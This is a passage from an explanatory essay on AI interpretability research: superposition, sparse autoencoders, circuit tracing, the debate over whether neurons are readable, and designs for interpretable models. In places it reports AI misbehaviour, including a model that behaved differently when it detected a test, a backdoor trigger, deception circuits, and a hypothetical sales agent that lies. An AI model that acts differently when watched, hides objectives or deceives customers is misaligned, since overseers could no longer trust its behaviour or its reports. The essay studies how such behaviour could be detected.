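In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that "recent advancements" had resolved the "black box" problem in AI, and it later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. They also report that Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the claim to US senators, admitted under pressure that it wasn't true, and that the programmer John Carmack, who signed the statement along with LeCun, said he hadn't proofread it. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

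Their own guess, at the other extreme, is that interpretability has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to being able to deal with the big problems in AI. Nobody can check this guess, because the range spans a factor of 100 and has no unit. Researchers can at least try to measure two narrower things: how many of a model's concepts they can identify, and how much of its computation they can explain.

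### More concepts than neurons

When a neural network processes text, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The obvious way to interpret a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. Researchers did this with some success in early image models, finding neurons that responded to wheels and to cars. But Amodei writes that when Anthropic tried it on language models, the great majority of neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

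The standard explanation is superposition, which means that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that hold five concepts. Treat the two activations as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, and draw five arrows of length 1 from the centre, 72 degrees apart, one for each concept. A later part of the network can check for a concept by measuring how far the point lies in the direction of that concept's arrow. If the arrow for "apple" is between those for "dog" and "heart", the measurements are:

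| Concepts present | Reading for dog | Reading for apple | Reading for heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

If the network counts readings above 0.5 as a yes, it will identify every concept correctly when only one is present. But when "dog" and "heart" occur together, it will wrongly detect "apple" and miss both "dog" and "heart". The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only if concepts seldom occur together, which is true of most concepts in most text. Anthropic's researchers tested this on a tiny network that had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons. When many features occurred at once, the network used one neuron for each of a few features, and when features were rare, it represented several with the same neurons.

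### Pulling the concepts apart

The main tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It works like this:

1. Researchers run the model on a great deal of text and record the activations at one layer each time, as a list of numbers *a*.
2. An encoder turns *a* into a much longer list *f*, whose entries are the strengths of possible features. None can be negative.
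3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from *f*. Its attempt is *â*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make ‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.
5. Researchers, or an AI model working for them, read the passages that activate each feature most and give it a name.

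In the two-neuron example, a point on the "dog" arrow could mean 1 unit of dog or 1.62 units of each of the two neighbouring concepts, which add up to the same point. The penalty is proportional to 1 for the first reading and 3.24 for the second, so the autoencoder correctly chooses dog. But 1 unit each of "dog" and "heart" produce the same point as 0.62 units of "apple". The penalty is then proportional to 2 for the correct reading and 0.62 for apple, so the autoencoder wrongly chooses apple. Such collisions are much less common in a layer with thousands of neurons, but the simplest description of the activations can still be wrong.

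The features can be surprisingly subtle. Amodei mentions one for hedging or hesitating, literally or figuratively, and another for musical genres that express discontent. Researchers can also test whether a feature influences the model's answers, which provides much better evidence than a label. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model began to mention the bridge in conversations about other subjects. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of features did not explain all of the model's calculations or show by itself that the model was safer.

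Anthropic found more than 30 million features in that model, a mid-sized commercial one from 2024. According to Simon Willison's weblog, OpenAI said it had also found 16 million patterns in GPT-4, which it described as often interpretable. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in its model.

That 3 percent is a rough figure, because researchers choose how many features an autoencoder has before training it, and nobody has counted the concepts in a model. Researchers have also trained autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often weren't enough to tell whether an autoencoder had picked up something a network had learned. A large number of features with sensible names is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than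 it seems.

### From Dallas to Austin

A list of concepts also doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas might answer "Austin" because it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or because it had memorised that "Austin" tends to follow questions about Dallas and capitals.

Anthropic's researchers settled this with a method called circuit tracing. They trained a stand-in for the model, in which features perform much of the computation that neurons perform in the original. They gave the stand-in the question, noted which features became active, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the ones after it. In Amodei's summary, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activated "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the activity representing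 Texas in the original model with the activity for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that answer.

This is level 3 understanding, which was out of reach a few years earlier. The same approach showed that a model writing a poem can plan a rhyme in advance. But the researchers wrote in 2025 that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even their successes captured a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Amodei wrote that people had found a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

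A success rate of a quarter of prompts probably also overstates how well researchers could explain an agent's work. The prompts were mostly short, and each trace explains the choice of only one token. An agent that repairs a program may produce thousands of tokens, many of which depend on earlier ones. If each trace had an independent one in four chance of success, researchers would explain ten tokens in a row about once in a million attempts. In practice the chances aren't independent, since the tokens in an easy passage are all easy to explain, and researchers don't need to explain every token. But explaining why an agent deleted a file may still take several successful traces of the tokens that led to the deletion.

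The computation required is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that training a stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and they call doing the same for a leading model intractable for now. Many recent models also send each token through only some of their parts, called experts. If a researcher alters an activation in one layer, later layers may use different experts, which makes it hard to tell what the alteration did by itself.

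A stand-in can also give the right answers without computing them the way the original does. Researchers usually check how closely its predictions match the original's, but this check gets less informative as models grow. Interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq explains why in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes. Destroying 95 percent of the circuits in the early model GPT-2 might change its predictions a lot, but in GPT-4 the remaining 5 percent might be enough to get most common predictions roughly right. A stand-in could therefore match a large model's predictions fairly well while missing most of its circuits.

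### Why Google DeepMind changed course

By 2025 some researchers had begun to doubt that sparse autoencoders were worth the effort. In March that year Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test that compared two ways of detecting requests with harmful intent. One used classifiers built from an autoencoder's features, and the other used a much older tool, the linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of request absent from its training data. The classifiers built from features did worse on those unfamiliar requests, which matter most for safety. The team put less of its effort into autoencoders after that.

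This was a serious setback, because the features were supposed to be the model's own concepts. If an autoencoder had separated those concepts cleanly, the one for harmful intent should have carried over to new requests better than a probe fitted to examples. Features may still be useful, because a probe can find only what its maker already knows to look for. An autoencoder might find something nobody had thought of, as happened with the length of DNA fragments in the Alzheimer's model.

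Later in 2025, Nanda and his colleagues set out a programme they call pragmatic interpretability. According to Barez and colleagues, its supporters don't think complete understanding is necessary, and they want researchers to do whatever is most likely to make powerful future models safe. They test methods on problems in today's models that resemble those they expect later, and they will use a method that ignores the model's internals if it works better.

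For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and suppressed it to see how the model behaved when it was less inclined to treat the situation as a test. They could do this without explaining how the model recognises tests. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *q*, the fraction of tests that a model recognises, and so makes a clean test record more informative. The researchers would still have to show that they had suppressed all of the model's awareness of being tested, and that doing so had changed nothing else.

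The same year, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on large sparse autoencoders, made the opposing case for what he calls ambitious interpretability. He wants to reverse-engineer models completely, because partial knowledge can't rule out a hidden way to fail. He accepts that current tools fall far short of this. He plans to start with loose standards of success, improve the methods until they meet those standards, and then tighten them.

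One of his standards is that if researchers claim a certain circuit produces the answer "Austin", the model should still give that answer when they disable everything else, and should stop giving it when they disable the circuit. These tests are strict, but a circuit can pass the first and still be incomplete. The model may have a second route to the same answer that takes over only when the circuit fails, or it may use a different mechanism for questions worded differently.

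Research on much smaller networks suggests how hard it is to explain a model completely. Barez and colleagues describe a series of attempts to explain toy networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic that includes working out the result of two shuffles in a row. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the method the networks had learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and offered a broader one that includes them.

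The dispute between the two programmes is partly about what would count as success. Nanda's approach is probably the better one for catching more faults next year, because probes need few resources and work on large models. But no number of probes will reach level 5. Gao may be right that level 5 requires complete understanding, but that is no reason to think anyone will achieve it in time. Researchers who try to build models that are easier to understand share his aim and avoid some of the difficulty, though their approach has drawbacks.

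### What partial knowledge can and can't do

Partial knowledge of a model already helps researchers predict its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers measured a model's activations before further training and predicted how well behaved the model would be afterwards. In other work, features linked to a broad kind of bad behaviour sometimes revealed the problem before ordinary tests did. These are modest examples of level 4 understanding, since researchers predicted something about behaviour they had not yet seen.

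Other results are less encouraging. A common way to change a model's behaviour is to take pairs of examples, such as an honest answer and a flattering one, calculate the average difference between the activations they produce, and add that difference to the activations while the model runs. This often works on the kind of example researchers used to make the correction, but poorly on related tasks. It also fails without warning, so a company that relied on it to stop a medical chatbot from agreeing with its patients might not notice when it stopped working.

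Researchers who understand only a small part of a model can still find a fault that involves many of its features. Suppose they can read 3 percent of the features, chosen at random. If a dangerous behaviour involves one feature, they have a 3 percent chance of being able to read it. If it involves 20, the chance that they can read at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent, and if it involves 100, about 95 percent. Low coverage is therefore a less serious problem than it seems, provided that bad behaviour involves many features. A simple classifier easily detected the hidden trigger in Hubinger's experiment, which is consistent with that condition.

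But autoencoders tend to pick up common concepts first, so the features that researchers have found aren't a random sample. Researchers can also read a feature without recognising what it contributes to. Barez and colleagues give the example of a safety team that examines the thousand features most relevant to malice, finds nothing wrong, and declares the model safer, although features with harmless labels were contributing to deception.

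They therefore ask researchers to state how much they examined. It is useful to report that "we found no deception circuit among the strongest tenth of the connections", but nobody can currently support the claim that a model has no deception circuit at all. If researchers searched only a stand-in for the model, they also can't be sure that the original has the same circuits.

### Were the neurons readable all along?

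Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, disputes much of this picture in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. He argues that the theory of superposition was largely a mistake, and that most neurons in modern models have one main function that a person can recognise. He had helped establish the older view through early work on image models and a 2023 project at OpenAI.

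The best-known evidence for the older view was a neuron in an image model called InceptionV1 that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it was detecting a V shape. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a clever person can invent a common theme for almost any two pictures, but a theme that also predicts how the neuron responds to other pictures is more likely to be right.

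Cammarata has a different explanation for neurons that still seem to mix meanings, which he calls recursive generalisation. He thinks a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words beginning with "pr". These examples are quite convincing about the neurons concerned, but he chose them, so they may not be typical.

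His figures cover more neurons:

| Model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that his project could interpret, out of all 307,200 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, in a preliminary audit | About 90% |

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate pole. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, about another 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata as reporting similar results in models with trillions of weights, with details to follow in a companion paper.

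The jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is misleading. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good but that some of its admirers went much too far, points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models and were measured by different standards. In the method that OpenAI's researchers used in 2023, one AI model wrote an explanation of a neuron, and another used the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on new text. An explanation scored well only if those predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. A correct description of a neuron's main function could still fail that test, for example because the neuron is also weakly active in many other places.

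Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures avoids the first problem but not the second. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since the margin of error on the 70 percent figure is only about 4 percentage points with a sample of 500.

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still look mixed. Whether a neuron has one meaning or two does depend on who is judging. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system of AI agents that sorts the texts activating a neuron into clusters of meaning, might split one neuron into a cluster about causes and another about the use of prepositions. Cammarata might call the same neuron one idea with an offshoot. He argues that the network treats such meanings as similar, which may well be true but needs to be tested by experiment.

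Even a perfect description of every neuron would leave most of level 3 undone, because researchers would still need to trace circuits to find out what the neurons do together. Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons that form about 47 billion pairs.

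Cammarata replies that each part of a network researchers understand makes the rest easier to understand, which he compares to a crossword, where each answer limits the possibilities for the ones that cross it. He thinks this may make it easier to understand a whole network than to pick out one vague property such as deception, which is probably made of smaller parts that nobody has named yet. He calls the most optimistic version of this argument highly speculative.

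If he is right about neurons, researchers can study them directly and may not need autoencoders, which can produce misleading features. That would remove one of the main technical reasons for pessimism. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and was among the essay's most enthusiastic readers, still says in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that interpretability is "very far from being solved". Nanda calls the essay interesting but says it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Goodfire also has a commercial reason to want the result to be true. For now, the result makes it more likely that researchers can identify most of the parts of a large model, but it gives much less evidence about whether they can explain how the parts work together.

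### When AI does the research

Anthropic wants interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027. Amodei announced this goal in April 2025, when he also bet that reliable diagnosis would be possible within five to ten years. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still say that interpretability methods explain only a fraction of what models do and become less reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

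It is also hard to tell whether the goal has been met, because checking that a tool detects most problems requires a list of known problems. Researchers can plant faults in a model and count how many the tool finds, as Anthropic did in its exercise with rival teams. But a tool that finds nine out of ten planted faults may do worse on faults that arise by themselves. Even if Anthropic succeeds, detecting most problems would fall far short of ruling out any particular one.

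Yudkowsky and Soares's guess looks a little less hopeless if progress compounds. If interpretability doubled its achievements every year, a rate assumed here only for illustration, it would take between 5.6 and 12.3 years to get from where they guess it is now to where it needs to be. That isn't far from Amodei's five to ten years. They are much more pessimistic than he is, partly because they expect the amount that needs to be understood to grow, as each generation of models is more complicated than the last.

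AI systems can now do some of the work of explaining models. Cammarata, for example, used modern AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL. But AI can also speed up the development of more capable models. Suppose researchers can initially explain 3 percent of the mechanisms in a leading model, and that each year the number of mechanisms doubles while the number they can explain triples. The share they can explain then grows by half each year and reaches 100 percent in just under nine years. If AI makes both explaining models and developing them twice as fast, it takes a little over four years.

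Now suppose the number of explained mechanisms grows by only 50 percent each year. The explained share then falls by a quarter every year, or by 44 percent if AI doubles the speed of both interpretability and capability research. Speeding up both equally only makes the existing trend play out faster. It also leaves less calendar time for lawmakers, whose work AI may not speed up nearly as much. Automation will close the gap only if it helps interpretability more than capability, or if interpretability was already catching up.

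There are decent reasons to think AI labour could help interpretability more. Labelling millions of neurons or features is tedious work that many copies of a model can do at once. Experiments on a network are also easy to repeat. And interpretability has so few researchers that extra labour should make a large difference.

The main reason to doubt that automated research will explain these models is that AI learns fastest where a computer can score the result. A computer can check whether a program runs, but there is no agreed way to score whether an explanation of a network is true. The 2023 method scores explanations by how well they predict a neuron's activity, but a system optimized for that score could learn to write explanations that predict activity well and explain little. Barez and colleagues warn of a loop in which AI helps to improve models that then do interpretability research,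 and the scores rise while understanding doesn't. They also cite an experiment in which tools for reading a model's activations gave AI investigators no clear advantage over questioning the model. Automation may currently help more with testing than with understanding.

People could check the explanations, and Barez and colleagues suggest that experts might review a random sample of about 5 percent. For 30 million features, that is 1.5 million explanations, which at one minute each would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. For a billion features, it would take over 400 years. A company could afford the review for 30 million features, and a far smaller sample would be enough if it only wanted to estimate the error rate. But a sample would probably miss a single bad explanation that hides a dangerous feature. An AI reviewer could check more explanations,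 but if it made a mistake, it would tend to repeat it throughout.

An easier approach is to ask the model to explain itself. Researchers have trained models to report hidden objectives that other training gave them, and some do so with high accuracy. Without such training, a model's explanation may only repeat the way people usually explain their reasoning, and it can change with the wording of the question. Barez and colleagues would treat these reports as hypotheses to test by experiment. They wouldn't accept a model's claim that it has no hidden objective, since a model that had one might well give the same answer.

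Much therefore depends on whether larger models are harder to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that they are. Cammarata thinks they may be easier, because each neuron in a larger network can have a narrower function, which is easier to recognise. His own figures, 70 percent for the old, small GPT-2 XL and 90 percent for the newer and much larger Qwen3-32B, fit that view. But the two models also differ in design and training, and one person's preliminary audits are weak evidence of a trend. If the companion paper applies the same standard to models of several sizes, it will be a much better test.

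## What it costs to make a system understandable

Explaining a finished model is hard partly because its developers trained it only to perform well. They could instead make it interpretable by design, building or training it from the start so that people can follow its internal steps. Whether companies will do this voluntarily depends largely on what they would have to give up. Carlsmith compares this to people buying flammable tables because nobody sells fire-resistant ones that are nearly as good. So it matters how good interpretable models could be.

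### Three rules against 130 questions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks a model can often be made interpretable with no loss of accuracy. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin and her colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for short lists of rules, and it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

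- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences; or
- any age with more than three earlier offences.

The rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The algorithm finds such lists by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

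Short lists also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a neural network, though. Rudin herself says that it is opaque because it is a trade secret, and that people could probably follow it if the company published it. Better evidence comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, which asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones, and one won a prize. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on the same data. Her team found faults in the data because they could read the models, and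 correcting those faults improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin's explanation is that many different models usually fit the same data about equally well. Suppose a model correctly predicts about 80 percent of 1,000 past cases. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so it is hard to tell from those cases whether the model is better or worse than one that is right 79 or 81 percent of the time. If many varied models fall within that range, at least one of them is probably simple enough for a person to follow. Rudin calls this collection of good models the Rashomon set. She says the argument gives reason to expect interpretable models in many fields but does not guarantee them, and she warns that finding them can take a lot of computation and expertise.

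The argument works best when the data come as a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. Photographs and text come as grids of colours and strings of tokens, so a model has to form its own concepts before it can apply any rule. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

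She doesn't discuss language models. Many equally good ones probably exist too, but none of them can be small. A model that can give the capital of every country must store those facts somewhere, and no list of three rules can replace them. The realistic hope is a language model whose parts people can read, even though it has far too many for anyone to read them all.

### Language models built to be read

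Leo Gao wants to reverse-engineer models completely and has tried to build models that make this easier. In most networks, each neuron connects to thousands of others. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

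Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and a later step copies the result to where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Here, explaining a mechanism (level 3) helped people predict behaviour in new situations (level 4). A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that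 people could interpret a substantial fraction of the surviving weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues say sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. They don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

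Another approach, which needs less compute, is to leave the weights alone and limit what passes between parts of the network. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, using models with about 200 million and 1.3 billion weights. In each layer, they put a bottleneck that lets only a few features through at a time in front of the block that transforms the numbers at each position. A formula generates the features' directions, so the chips can calculate them quickly instead of fetching them from memory.

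The block receives only the listed features, which avoids a problem with sparse autoencoders, whose features may not be the ones the model uses. On three well-studied tasks, researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than they needed with an autoencoder. However, the features scored lower than an autoencoder's when an AI model tried to describe them. The steps that move information between positions have no bottleneck, because adding one made the results harder to interpret.

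Mack and colleagues estimate that their models cost 8 to 14 times as much to train as ordinary ones of similar ability. Their larger model needed 6.7 times as much text and took 1.22 times as long to process each token, making it about 8 times as expensive. A smaller model needed 9.4 times as much text and took 1.47 times as long per token, making it about 14 times as expensive. The larger model's lower ratio is encouraging, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend.

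### Explaining the last step

The largest of these attempts is a model with eight billion weights that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first model that can trace any token it produces to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the company's full account of how the model works.

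The team first used an automatic system to label more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses its output, it splits its internal state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

Here *k* contains the labelled concepts, *u* contains about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and *ε* is the remainder. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from *k*, *u* and *ε*. So an engineer can see how much each concept raised or lowered the score, and strengthen or weaken a concept.

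The team kept the leftover part as a compromise. Removing it during training of a smaller test model forced everything through the concepts but reduced performance too much. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes earlier designs that made the same compromise, adding an unlabelled pathway because a strict bottleneck reduced performance. In the finished Steerling, the concepts account for about 89 percent of the output by the company's measure.

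Before it was trained to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks. Six ordinary models of similar size averaged 57.8 percent, though they had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues reasonably call this competitive. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and five ordinary models averaged 45.4 percent, so the gap grew from 11 to 26 percent of the ordinary models' average. These comparisons can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability, because the models also differ in data and training.

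The team ran a fairer test at smaller sizes, training the same model with and without the concepts. Over a thousandfold range of computing power, the concepts had a small effect on performance that did not grow. If this continued in much larger models, this kind of interpretability would involve almost no loss of performance. But Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, more than 250 times as many. Newer frontier models probably took even more.

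A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts causing its decisions. Turning the concepts up and watching the output is a good way to check. When the team first tried this, about a third of the concepts they tested did not respond at any strength. Extra training raised the average score for how strongly a concept appeared in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91, with more fluent writing. These results suggest that the concepts influence the output, but not yet very reliably.

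A more basic limit is that the concepts explain only the last step. The module that contains them has about 4 percent of Steerling's weights, and the rest is a transformer that determines which concepts to activate. If a sales agent built this way lied about a refund, its owner might see that "refund policy" and "reassurance" contributed to the sentence, but not why the agent reassured the customer with a lie.

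| Approach | Largest size reported | What becomes readable | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for simple tasks | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |
| Mack and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | What enters one kind of block in each layer | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Madsen and colleagues | 8 billion weights | How concepts contribute to each output | Small effect on performance in like-for-like tests |

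Less demanding methods explain less of the computation. This pattern rests on three projects that measured those demands differently, but it means that what it takes to make the last step readable is a poor guide to what it takes to reach level 3 understanding.

A fixed multiple of computing power can also be expressed as a delay. Suppose the computing power used for frontier models grows fourfold each year, which is near Epoch AI's estimate for recent years. A developer who needs 8 to 14 times as much would be 1.5 to 1.9 years behind, and one who needs 100 to 1,000 times as much would be 3.3 to 5 years behind. The shorter delay is about the size of the lead that Amodei hopes chip controls will give democracies. A company with such a lead could use it to build a more readable model, but one in a close race would fall behind. The calculation assumes that the multiple stays the same in far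 larger models, which nobody has tested.

### Building something else

Two proposals would make it easier to build understandable systems by changing the kind of system developers build. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues set out one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want to replace agents with a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

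Uncertainty matters because the most likely theory can be wrong. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that one theory is true, under which a planned action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm, and a 10 percent chance that another is true, under which the chance of harm is 50 percent. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent, while one that weighed both would estimate it at about 5 percent (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051). Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI in this way to block dangerous actions by ordinary agents.

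Their paper is a research plan and doesn't demonstrate a working system at the scale of today's models. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop one. Like Karnofsky's tool AI, the design has to overcome a commercial problem, since a system that only answers questions gives up the money that agents earn by acting. Selling it as a safety check for agents would partly avoid this, but people would then depend on its predictions of what those agents would do, and a network that predicts well can itself be opaque.

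David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed the other approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). This approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the AI system's actions will be safe if the world model is correct. A separate program, simple enough for people to trust, checks the proof.

For example, suppose a water tank holds 100 litres, and an AI system has written a controller that checks the level every two minutes and shuts the inlet if it is above 90 litres. According to the world model, water enters at no more than 5 litres a minute. If the level is 90 litres or below at one check, it can rise by at most 10 litres before the next, so the tank can't overflow. This proof doesn't require anyone to understand the AI system that wrote the controller, but it does depend on the world model. If a faulty pipe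 lets in 8 litres a minute, 16 litres could enter between checks, and the tank could overflow even though the proof is valid.

A team in Australia spent roughly 20 person-years proving that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, about a thousandth as many as GPT-2 XL. Later tools can handle larger networks, but usually only to check narrow properties, such as whether a tiny change to a picture will alter the label the network gives it.

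AI may make proofs much easier to produce, because a trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Describing the world accurately is harder. Engineers can specify a water tank or a chip, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harming a customer, let alone a reliable model of everything a sales agent might say to one. Proof therefore suits bounded tasks in well-understood settings far better than an instruction to make as much money as possible.

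### When the understandable model earns more

A simple market model shows how much performance a company could afford to sacrifice. It is only an illustration. Suppose buyers spend $100 million a year on AI models. A share *s* of this depends on explanations that an opaque model cannot give. An understandable model can earn that share, but it performs worse and so loses a fraction *d* of the rest. As fractions of the whole market:

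- the opaque model earns 1 − *s*;
- the understandable model earns *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*).

The understandable model earns more if *s* is greater than *d*(1 − *s*), or equivalently, if *d* is less than *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Share needing explanations (*s*) | Largest affordable loss (*d*) | Opaque model earns | Understandable model earns if *d* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | $80 million | $92 million |
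| 5% | About 5% | $95 million | $90.5 million |

The 10 percent loss is worth accepting in only one of the two markets. How buyers and regulators behave determines which one is closer to the real market.

The model leaves out the extra cost of building and running an understandable system. If this cost is a share *c* of the whole market, the condition becomes *d* < (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*). When *s* is 20 percent and *c* is 10 percent, the company can afford to lose only 12.5 percent of the other revenue. When *s* is 5 percent and *c* is still 10 percent, the company can't come out ahead even if the two systems perform equally well.

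The fraction *d* also measures lost revenue, which may be very different from lost performance. If a model scores 10 percent lower on benchmarks, customers might not notice, or nearly all of them might switch to the best model available. Rudin adds that competitors can copy a model anybody can read. She doubts that a company could make money from the three-rule list, even though it predicts as well as COMPAS.

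Perhaps the most important omission is that one company could sell both kinds of model, the understandable one to lenders and hospitals and the opaque one to everybody else. It would then earn the full $100 million, less the cost of a second product. This would satisfy the demand for explanations but leave the most capable agents opaque.

### Reasoning in words

One form of readability, the chain of thought, has also improved AI models' performance. A chain of thought is the text in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed in 2022 that prompting a large model to reason this way raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 18 to 57 percent. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length because it made them better at maths and programming. In the market model, *d* was therefore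 negative for this form of readability.

Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer because it does a limited amount of calculation for each token. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to get 408. The text serves as working memory, and people happen to be able to read it.

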